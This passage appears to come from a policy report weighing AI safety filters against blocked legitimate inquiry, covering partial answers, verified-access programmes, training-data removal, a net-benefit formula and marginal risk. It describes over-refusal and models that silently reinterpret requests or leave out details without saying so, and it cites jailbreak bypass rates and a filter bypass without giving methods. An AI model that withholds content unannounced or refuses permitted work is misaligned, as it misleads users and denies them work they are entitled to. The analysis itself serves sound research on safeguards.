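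People may prefer partial answers because they don't realise what is missing. User ratings can't show how often this happens, because a history teacher told only that Rwandan radio stations "spread hatred" may still rate the answer highly. Unlike ordinary users, OpenAI's reviewers saw two replies side by side, so they could often tell what one had left out. Li and colleagues also describe models that reinterpret a request as a harmless one without telling the user, who then gets a complete answer to a different question.

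A short notice would fix much of this. It could name the kind of detail the model has withheld, explain why, and tell the user where a person with a legitimate need might find it. GPT-5 did roughly this in the fireworks case. But OpenAI's description of the three kinds of reply requires a reason only when the model refuses, and users can mistake general guidance for a full answer. Developers could change the reward so that a partial answer scores badly for helpfulness if it looks complete.

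In answers about weapons, a notice that something has been left out can itself help an attacker. If a model writes that it has left out how to stabilise a compound, an attacker learns that stability is the problem to solve. "I have left out production details" is safer, and a student can still see that the answer is incomplete. Answers about history don't have this problem, because the model could simply include the missing fact.

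Omissions are also harder for outsiders to monitor than refusals. Dai and colleagues noticed unannounced changes in OpenAI's refusals because they could count refusals every two weeks. If a company made its answers on abortion gradually vaguer, the number of refusals might not change. Companies could publish a dated record of changes to their policies. Researchers could test the notices by giving people partial answers with and without a notice and asking what they think is missing.

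### Verified access

General guidance is of little use to a virologist who needs the details. Verified access, which BioTIER assumes for its dual-use tier, lets such users get the details after a check.

According to Anthropic, its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Mythos 5.2, the most capable of these for biology, goes only to organisations the company has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Anthropic requires their data to be kept for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse.

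Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use but which has stricter safeguards. Those safeguards made almost no difference on one benchmark of scientific research tasks, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. They affect toxicologists much more, because Fable often passes their questions to a weaker model. Researchers may be able to get most of the benefit of Mythos from a smaller model, though. On a protein design test, Mythos scored 85.1%, and the smaller Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the programme relaxes Opus's safeguards enough for this kind of work, Anthropic could help many protein engineers without giving them its strongest model.

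OpenAI runs a similar programme for computer security. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who could show that they work as defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out the levels that applied to GPT-5.5 in mid-2026:

| Level | Who gets it | What it is for |
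|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, ranking vulnerabilities and checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger checks | Simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test |

Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, its security skills and the work it plans to do. It also weighs the risk, the applicant's identity and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Approved users still face some refusals. They also may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers, because checking a company achieves little if it can then pass the model on to thousands of people OpenAI hasn't checked.

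Verification is still an imperfect guide to a user's purpose. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and some might have passed a credential check if they had lived in a country where Anthropic offers Claude. Verification does identify a person and an institution to hold responsible, which a filter cannot do from a single anonymous request.

### People who are hard to verify

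A hospital laboratory or a bank's security team can easily supply the information these programmes require. A student has no professional record, and an independent researcher may have no organisation to vouch for them. It is sensible for OpenAI to consider who can strengthen the wider field when places are limited, but this favours people who are already established.

Even established professionals can fail to get into a trusted-access programme. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying as an individual for work unconnected with the job. The identity check succeeded, but OpenAI's system rejected the application, and support staff said they had no way to escalate it. Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved the same person instantly. This is one complaint, and a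 software fault may have caused it, but without an appeal the applicant is still denied access, just as if the rejection were deliberate.

Contracts can put off small organisations too. OpenAI's terms require business customers in the programme to cover OpenAI's costs if someone breaks the rules using their credentials and a third party claims damages. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A bank can insure itself against that, but a three-person charity that helps journalists secure their phones might reasonably decline to sign.

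Cheaper subscriptions do not solve this problem. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted places for a year, which lowers the price of Claude but does not change its safeguards. Anthropic's terms also limit the plan to heads of research groups, or people of equivalent standing, at accredited universities and non-profit institutes. A doctoral student could presumably get a place through a supervisor, but someone without a supervisor could not.

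Distance makes access harder for researchers in poorer countries. A reviewer in San Francisco will recognise Johns Hopkins but may know nothing about a provincial institute in Malawi, whose staff may be closest to the next outbreak. Governments can also limit access. After the US lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations. An earlier expansion of Project Glasswing, the company's scheme for defenders of critical software, added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries but still left out most of the world.

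Verified access can reduce the number of false refusals while distributing the remaining ones more unequally. Suppose a filter refuses 1,000 people who have legitimate dual-use questions, 600 of them at well-known institutions and 400 elsewhere. A verified-access programme then approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Refusals fall from 1,000 to 420, but the share received by people outside well-known institutions rises from 40% to 86%.

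Companies could narrow the gap without abandoning the checks. They could let a university vouch for its students, as libraries do when they admit readers to restricted collections. Regional science academies could vouch for institutes that a foreign company doesn't know. A company could also approve a single project, which requires less trust than approving a person for everything, and have a human reviewer reconsider rejections. This would take staff time, but the expense seems modest for a programme that protects against engineered pandemics.

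Identity verification should be limited to subjects that need it. Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens already accept this kind of supervision, but nobody should have to show identification to read about the Tulsa massacre. Checking identities links people's names to their questions, and some will stop asking.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Verified access and filters both depend on the company controlling the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, but it can still decide what the model learns during training.

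Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data of an open-weight model. The model scores 80% on a hacking test, when it would otherwise have scored 90%. The developer's previous model scored 30%.

The removal doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%, but it loses only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so the developer still releases a model that is far better at hacking than the last one. The effect could well be this limited because breaking into software draws heavily on general programming skill. A model that is very good at finding mistakes in code can work out how to exploit some of them without training on attack manuals, and no developer will remove ordinary programming from the training data. Removal might achieve more where the dangerous knowledge consists of specialised facts that a model couldn't easily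 work out, such as the results of particular experiments on a virus.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model has the advantage that users cannot switch the protection off. To restore the knowledge, they have to find the material and train the model on it. A capable attacker could do that, or could paste a hacking guide into the prompt, but less capable attackers, who are more numerous, would find it harder.

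Removing hacking ability from a model weakens it for every user, so a hospital technician who wants to test the hospital's own network gets the same weaker model as a criminal. A company that uses a filter can raise the threshold, correct a mistake or make an exception for a verified defender, but after removal it has no fuller model to offer the technician unless it trains a second version. A single hacking score also doesn't measure how much defenders lost, because finding a weakness takes the same skill whether the user means to repair it or exploit it.

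The technician does not see a refusal either. The model misses a vulnerability it might otherwise have caught, and this looks like an ordinary mistake. Similarly, a model trained on filtered text about social groups can give a less detailed answer without any error message. The developer can reduce this problem by disclosing the removal and its effect on the score. Someone who knows the model is weaker at attacks can use a second tool to check the network.

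## Weighing harm prevented against inquiry blocked

A developer gives up some legitimate inquiry to prevent some harm, whether it blocks a question, answers part of it or leaves the subject out of the training data. A short formula combines the two. Most of its inputs are uncertain, but it helps to know which ones matter.

### The net benefit of a filter

For a safety filter, the average net benefit per request is:

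p × d × h × (1 − r) − (1 − p) × f × c

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of requests that are harmful |
| d | Share of harmful requests that the filter catches |
| h | Expected harm from answering one harmful request |
| r | Share of that harm that would occur anyway, for example through another model |
| f | Share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks |
| c | Cost of one false refusal |

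The part before the minus sign is the harm prevented, and the part after it is the cost to people with legitimate questions.

A hypothetical filter checks a million questions, 10 of them harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and blocks 5% of the rest, so it stops 9 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. If none of the harm would occur anyway (r = 0), the filter breaks even when preventing one harmful answer is worth blocking about 5,600 legitimate questions (50,000 divided by 9). This calculation doesn't require a separate value for h or c.

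If the developer cuts false refusals by 85%, the reduction Anthropic gave for Fable's biology filter, and the filter still catches the same nine requests, the break-even point falls to about 830 blocked questions. If half the harm would occur anyway, the filter prevents half as much, and the break-even point doubles with or without that cut.

The rarity of harmful requests matters most in this example. If 3% of the questions were harmful, the same filter would break even if one harmful answer did as much damage as 1.8 blocked questions. That share is realistic for Grok's picture edits, since Fontana and colleagues confirmed sexualised edits of real people in about 3% of the conversations where Grok made an image. Blocking everything their model flagged would have stopped 1,526 of these conversations and 1,117 others, so with r = 0 the break-even point is 0.7. Even if nine-tenths of the harm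 had occurred anyway, it would be only about 7. Few people would think that an undressed picture of a stranger does less damage than seven blocked photo edits.

Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts hide this effect. On the prompts that Weidener and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a better choice than Grok 4.20 if missing a harmful request was at least 1.6 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If the error rates stayed the same but only one request in 100,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be about 160,000 times as bad for Claude to be the better choice. Youden's J, which is d minus f, doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are.

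An average can also hide a poor tradeoff. Suppose the stricter filter catches 9 of the 10 harmful requests and blocks 50,000 legitimate ones, while a looser threshold would have caught 8 and blocked 10,000. The looser filter blocks 1,250 legitimate requests for each harmful one it catches, but catching the ninth means blocking another 40,000. Someone who would accept at most 10,000 blocked requests to prevent one harmful answer should prefer the looser filter, even though the stricter one stays within that limit on average, at about 5,600.

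### Which terms anyone has measured

Researchers have measured d and f fairly often, though mostly on test prompts. These tests usually count single attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts bypass safeguards about half the time. Suppose the ten harmful requests in the example come from ten people, each willing to try ten times, and the filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt. It then catches every attempt by only about 35% of these people, and the break-even point rises from 5,600 blocked questions to about 14,300.

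The share of harmful requests is hard to measure. A company can easily count what its filter flags, but that count can far exceed the number of harmful requests. The invented filter flags 5% of questions when only 0.001% are harmful. Real detectors have the same problem on a smaller scale. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) looked for users abusing chatbots, using a word list and the harassment category of a moderation filter. Together these flagged 3.00% of user messages. After checking how often the flags were right, the paper estimated that 0.90% of messages were abusive. Of the messages flagged only by the moderation filter, 8.1% were abusive.

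Counts of banned accounts are even less useful for estimating p. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Anthropic can ban an account for using Claude in an unsupported country, and one person can open many accounts, so the rise could have little to do with dangerous questions.

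OpenAI has come closer with a method it tried for GPT-5.4 Thinking and again for GPT-5.5, which estimates problem behaviour on a sample of conversations that resemble real use, with identifying details removed. The rate of disallowed answers in such a sample is roughly p × (1 − d), the rate of harmful requests that got through, so it gives p only if d is also known. The labels also need checking. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate disallowed text, which its policy permits.

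Nobody has measured h for help with weapons, and almost as little is known about c. Votes on refusals give partial evidence about c. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from LMArena, the comparison site then known as Chatbot Arena. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, refusals because the model lacked an ability or information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. People therefore seem to resent a moral refusal more than an admission of incapacity, although they minded ethical refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive. But these votes measure annoyance. A vaccine researcher and a would-be blackmailer may both vote against a refusal, and neither vote records what the person failed to learn.

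### Where blocked users go

The main reason r is above zero is displacement, meaning that blocked users move to another model or source. Uplift trials are only partly useful for estimating displacement, because they have compared AI with the internet and not with the best open-weight model.

Kireyev and Vitorino used comparisons from LMArena to study displacement between language models. They fitted a discrete choice model, which estimates from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. Here the options are language models, and the features are the quality of an answer and the chance of getting one at all.

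In a hypothetical case, a strict proprietary model gives answers worth 10 points, an open-weight model gives answers worth 6, and a refusal is worth nothing. Everyone prefers the strict model for safe prompts. But if it refuses 60% of risky prompts and the open-weight model refuses 10%, the strict model averages 4 points on those prompts and the open-weight model averages 5.4. People with risky prompts therefore choose the open-weight model, even though its answers are worse.

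Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates suggest that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but that their higher refusal rates let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. This is good evidence that refusals affect which model people prefer, but weaker evidence about how many would switch, since an LMArena user already has both replies on the screen. Switching is much harder for a hospital whose staff can use only one approved chatbot.

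The estimates also affect both halves of the formula, because many risky prompts are legitimate. If half the attackers and half the honest users find an equally good answer elsewhere, the harm prevented and the inquiry lost both fall by half, and the break-even point stays at 5,600 blocked questions. It doubles only if the attackers find substitutes and the honest users don't. Critics who call filters pointless because open-weight models exist should therefore accept that those models also reduce the loss to researchers.

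Making every company refuse the same prompts would close off some of these substitutes, which should lower r and raise c. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that such a rule could also concentrate the market in favour of proprietary models, because open models would lose their advantage on risky prompts. They describe an efficient frontier of policies, along which a regulator can increase safety only by accepting more concentration. The regulator would have to choose a point on that frontier, and concentration also threatens inquiry if a few companies decide what most people can ask.

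Changes to filters could provide better data on switching between models than changes in price. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, studied a service that offers many companies' models through one connection, so switching takes little technical effort. Lisk had trouble estimating demand because the prices of individual models barely moved. Filters can change abruptly, as Fable's did on 7 August. If the service shared request counts by subject, researchers could check whether biology requests moved between models that week. The counts would show switching by ordinary biologists, but attackers are too few to show up in them.

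### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The comparison behind r owes much to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much open-weight models add to the risk that society already faces from closed models and older tools such as web search. They call this addition marginal risk, and adapt a method from computer security to assess it:

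1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm occurs already.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what the models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six.

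"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. It judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made without consent. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but an open model adapted to produce pictures of a particular person let people without any skill make them on a phone or a laptop.

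The judgement about vulnerabilities has not lasted. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit them better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos is a closed model, but the *International AI Safety Report* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues had stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Because that assumption failed, an estimate of r needs to include the date it was made.

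They also concede that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risk. The second half of the formula would add one.

Companies now use the idea routinely. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable scores very low on that criterion because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, so r is close to 1. For biology, Anthropic wrote that Fable could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else", which implies that r is close to 0. Both claims may be true, but outsiders can check the first far more easily, since anyone can give the same code to another model.

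The result depends heavily on which tools count as existing means. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently state which they use. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with the internet alone. Four companies then release models in turn, and each model adds one percentage point. Compared with the internet alone, the fourth model adds four points, and r is 0.2. Compared with the third model, it adds one point, and r is 0.8. Each company can truthfully report adding only one point, even though together they raise the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%.

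Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, refer in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might then weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. OpenAI says it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues argue that companies can seldom verify a rival's capabilities or safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If one popular chatbot handles suicide badly, a second one that does the same will reach more people in crisis, even if its marginal risk is judged to be small.

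*marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains the blunter moral objection that the concept of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risks because other companies take them too. The objection has some force. If three companies each independently had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, removing one would lower the total risk only from 87.5% to 75%, but that 12.5-point difference would not justify a company taking a 50% risk. The objection is weaker against using r to judge a filter, because a filter protects nobody if it sends every attacker to an equally good substitute. It is still a good reason to report total risk alongside marginal risk.

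Percentages can mislead here as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### How a tiny chance of catastrophe takes over

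In biology, one very bad outcome can outweigh all the other harms and benefits combined. Suppose someone would accept a million blocked questions to save one life. If each block wastes ten minutes, that is about 19 years of people's time, so the trade is not outlandish. At that rate, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be as bad as 100 billion blocked questions.

The table uses the earlier example of a filter that stops 9 harmful requests and 50,000 legitimate ones, with r = 0. The unit for all values is one blocked question.

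| Chance that one harmful answer leads to the epidemic | Harm prevented | Inquiry blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 900,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 18 million | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 900 | 50,000 |

The filter does far more good than harm if the chance is one in a million, but more than fifty times as much harm as good if it is one in a billion. Nobody can tell these chances apart by experiment, and neither would seem wrong to most people.

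Forecasts are the best substitute, and they vary a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it by April 2025. In a later survey by the institute, which also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage, the median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If estimates of the danger from a single answer varied as much, one forecaster could put it at one in a million and another at one in 200 million, and they would disagree about whether to have the filter.

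The same experts gave a median forecast of 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and 0.4% if governments and companies also took several precautions. The difference amounts to at least 850 expected deaths a year, equivalent to 850 million blocked questions at the rate above, which would justify very strict filters. But the precautions included closed model weights and screening of orders for synthetic DNA as well as protection against jailbreaks, so filters can't account for the whole reduction. The scenario is also far from the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, in which about 5% of novices with AI finished the core tasks.

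*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a more disciplined way to guess. It breaks an attack into steps, uses historical rates and expert review to estimate each step for attackers without language models, and then estimates what the models add. This makes it easier to see which step people disagree about, but estimating the risk of an attack that has never happened still involves guesswork.

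Small chances can also count against a filter, because some blocked questions come from people who work on vaccines. In the first row of the table, the filter's advantage disappears if each blocked question had a one in 6 billion chance of preventing an equally bad epidemic. Nobody can rule that out either. A tiny probability therefore deserves weight only when somebody can explain how the harm would happen and why this particular answer would contribute. Without that requirement, the same arithmetic would justify both blocking a school chemistry lesson and prohibiting the block.

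### Objections to adding it all up

Many losses of knowledge are hard to value, and using an average can be worse than assigning no value at all. Suppose that 49,900 of the 50,000 false refusals waste a minute each and the other 100 each set a researcher back a month, or 160 hours. Those 100 then account for about 95% of the lost time. A company that cut false refusals by 85% but left those 100 in place would recover only about 4% of it. Time is also a poor measure of the loss to a student who never learns that a massacre happened. The break-even figure partly avoids this difficulty, since people can judge whether preventing one harmful answer is worth blocking 5,600 questions of a given kind without converting either to hours or money. They should judge school biology and virology separately. Sometimes one filter makes fewer errors of both kinds than another, and no such judgment is needed.

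The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. Fifty thousand blocks might affect 50,000 people once each or 500 toxicologists a hundred times each, and the result would be the same. The toxicologists bear nearly all the burden of protection that everyone enjoys. With Grok the positions are reversed, since the users who make the pictures gain and the women in them are harmed. One response is to calculate the burden on each group separately, and to count a refusal more heavily when the person has no supervisor or library to turn to. This requires a moral judgement, as does treating all refusals alike. Another option is to compensate the toxicologists with free verified access, which would leave the filter in place and shift some of the burden onto the company.

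Some philosophers would object to making this trade-off at all, because rights are supposed to protect people from such calculations. If ten million royalists were each slightly offended by a limerick about their king, their combined offence could justify blocking it. Similarly, if enough users were amused by altering a woman's photograph, their amusement could outweigh the harm to her. Both results seem wrong. Mills's proportionality test suggests first deciding which harms may count, such as violations of other people's rights, and then asking whether the filter is a proportionate way to prevent them. The first step would exclude the royalists' offence. The second still needs something like the formula, because nobody can judge proportion without some idea of how much harm a filter prevents and how many people it obstructs.

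Finally, a company can't take back a recipe for a virus the way it can correct a false refusal a month later. Anthropic relied on this kind of argument when it blocked almost all biology on Fable, writing that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Precaution makes most sense when the worst error is permanent and better information is expected soon, and both were true in June. The argument applies even more strongly to publishing a model's weights, which, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, nobody can withdraw afterwards.

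Precaution is a much weaker reason to keep a broad filter indefinitely. Some losses from blocking are permanent too, such as a treatment that arrives too late for a patient. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework omits the opportunity cost of not releasing a model. A company that invokes precaution could set a date by which it will either produce evidence for the strict filter or loosen it.

### Data that companies could publish

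A company that sets a threshold implicitly decides how much weight to give blocked questions relative to harm prevented, even if it never calculates that weight. If it published p, d and f, outsiders could calculate the weight and dispute it. They currently have little information to work with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

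Appeals are the easiest data to collect. Companies could report, for each subject, how many people challenged a block, how many challenges succeeded and how long the answer took. The figures would help find the worst mistakes, as librarians' complaints did at Clarivate. They would not give f, because people who never noticed a block, or who gave up on their topic, don't appeal.

A random sample of blocked requests would be more reliable, if specialists read them and marked each one legitimate, harmful or impossible to judge. In the invented example, only 9 of about 50,000 blocked requests are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about five times out of six. Finding none would suggest only that the filter had stopped fewer than about 150 harmful requests. That would show that nearly all the blocks are false refusals, but the break-even point could still be anywhere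 above about 330. Reviewers should therefore read a larger share of the requests that the filter scores as most dangerous. OpenAI's sampling of conversations suggests that a company can do this with names and other identifying details removed, though an unusual research question can be enough to identify its author.

Trials of different thresholds could measure the harm done by a false refusal. For requests that score just above the current threshold and very probably come from honest people, a company could randomly assign users to that threshold or a slightly looser one. It could then compare how many in each group rephrased the question, dropped the subject or cancelled their subscription. A short survey a week later could ask whether they had found the answer elsewhere, and how good it was. This would give estimates of c and of displacement among legitimate users, for which there is now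 almost no evidence.

Such a trial couldn't measure how many more harmful requests the looser threshold lets through, because either group would contain too few of them. To measure that, the company would have to run the same simulated attacks against both thresholds, with several attempts at each, and publish the two catch rates.
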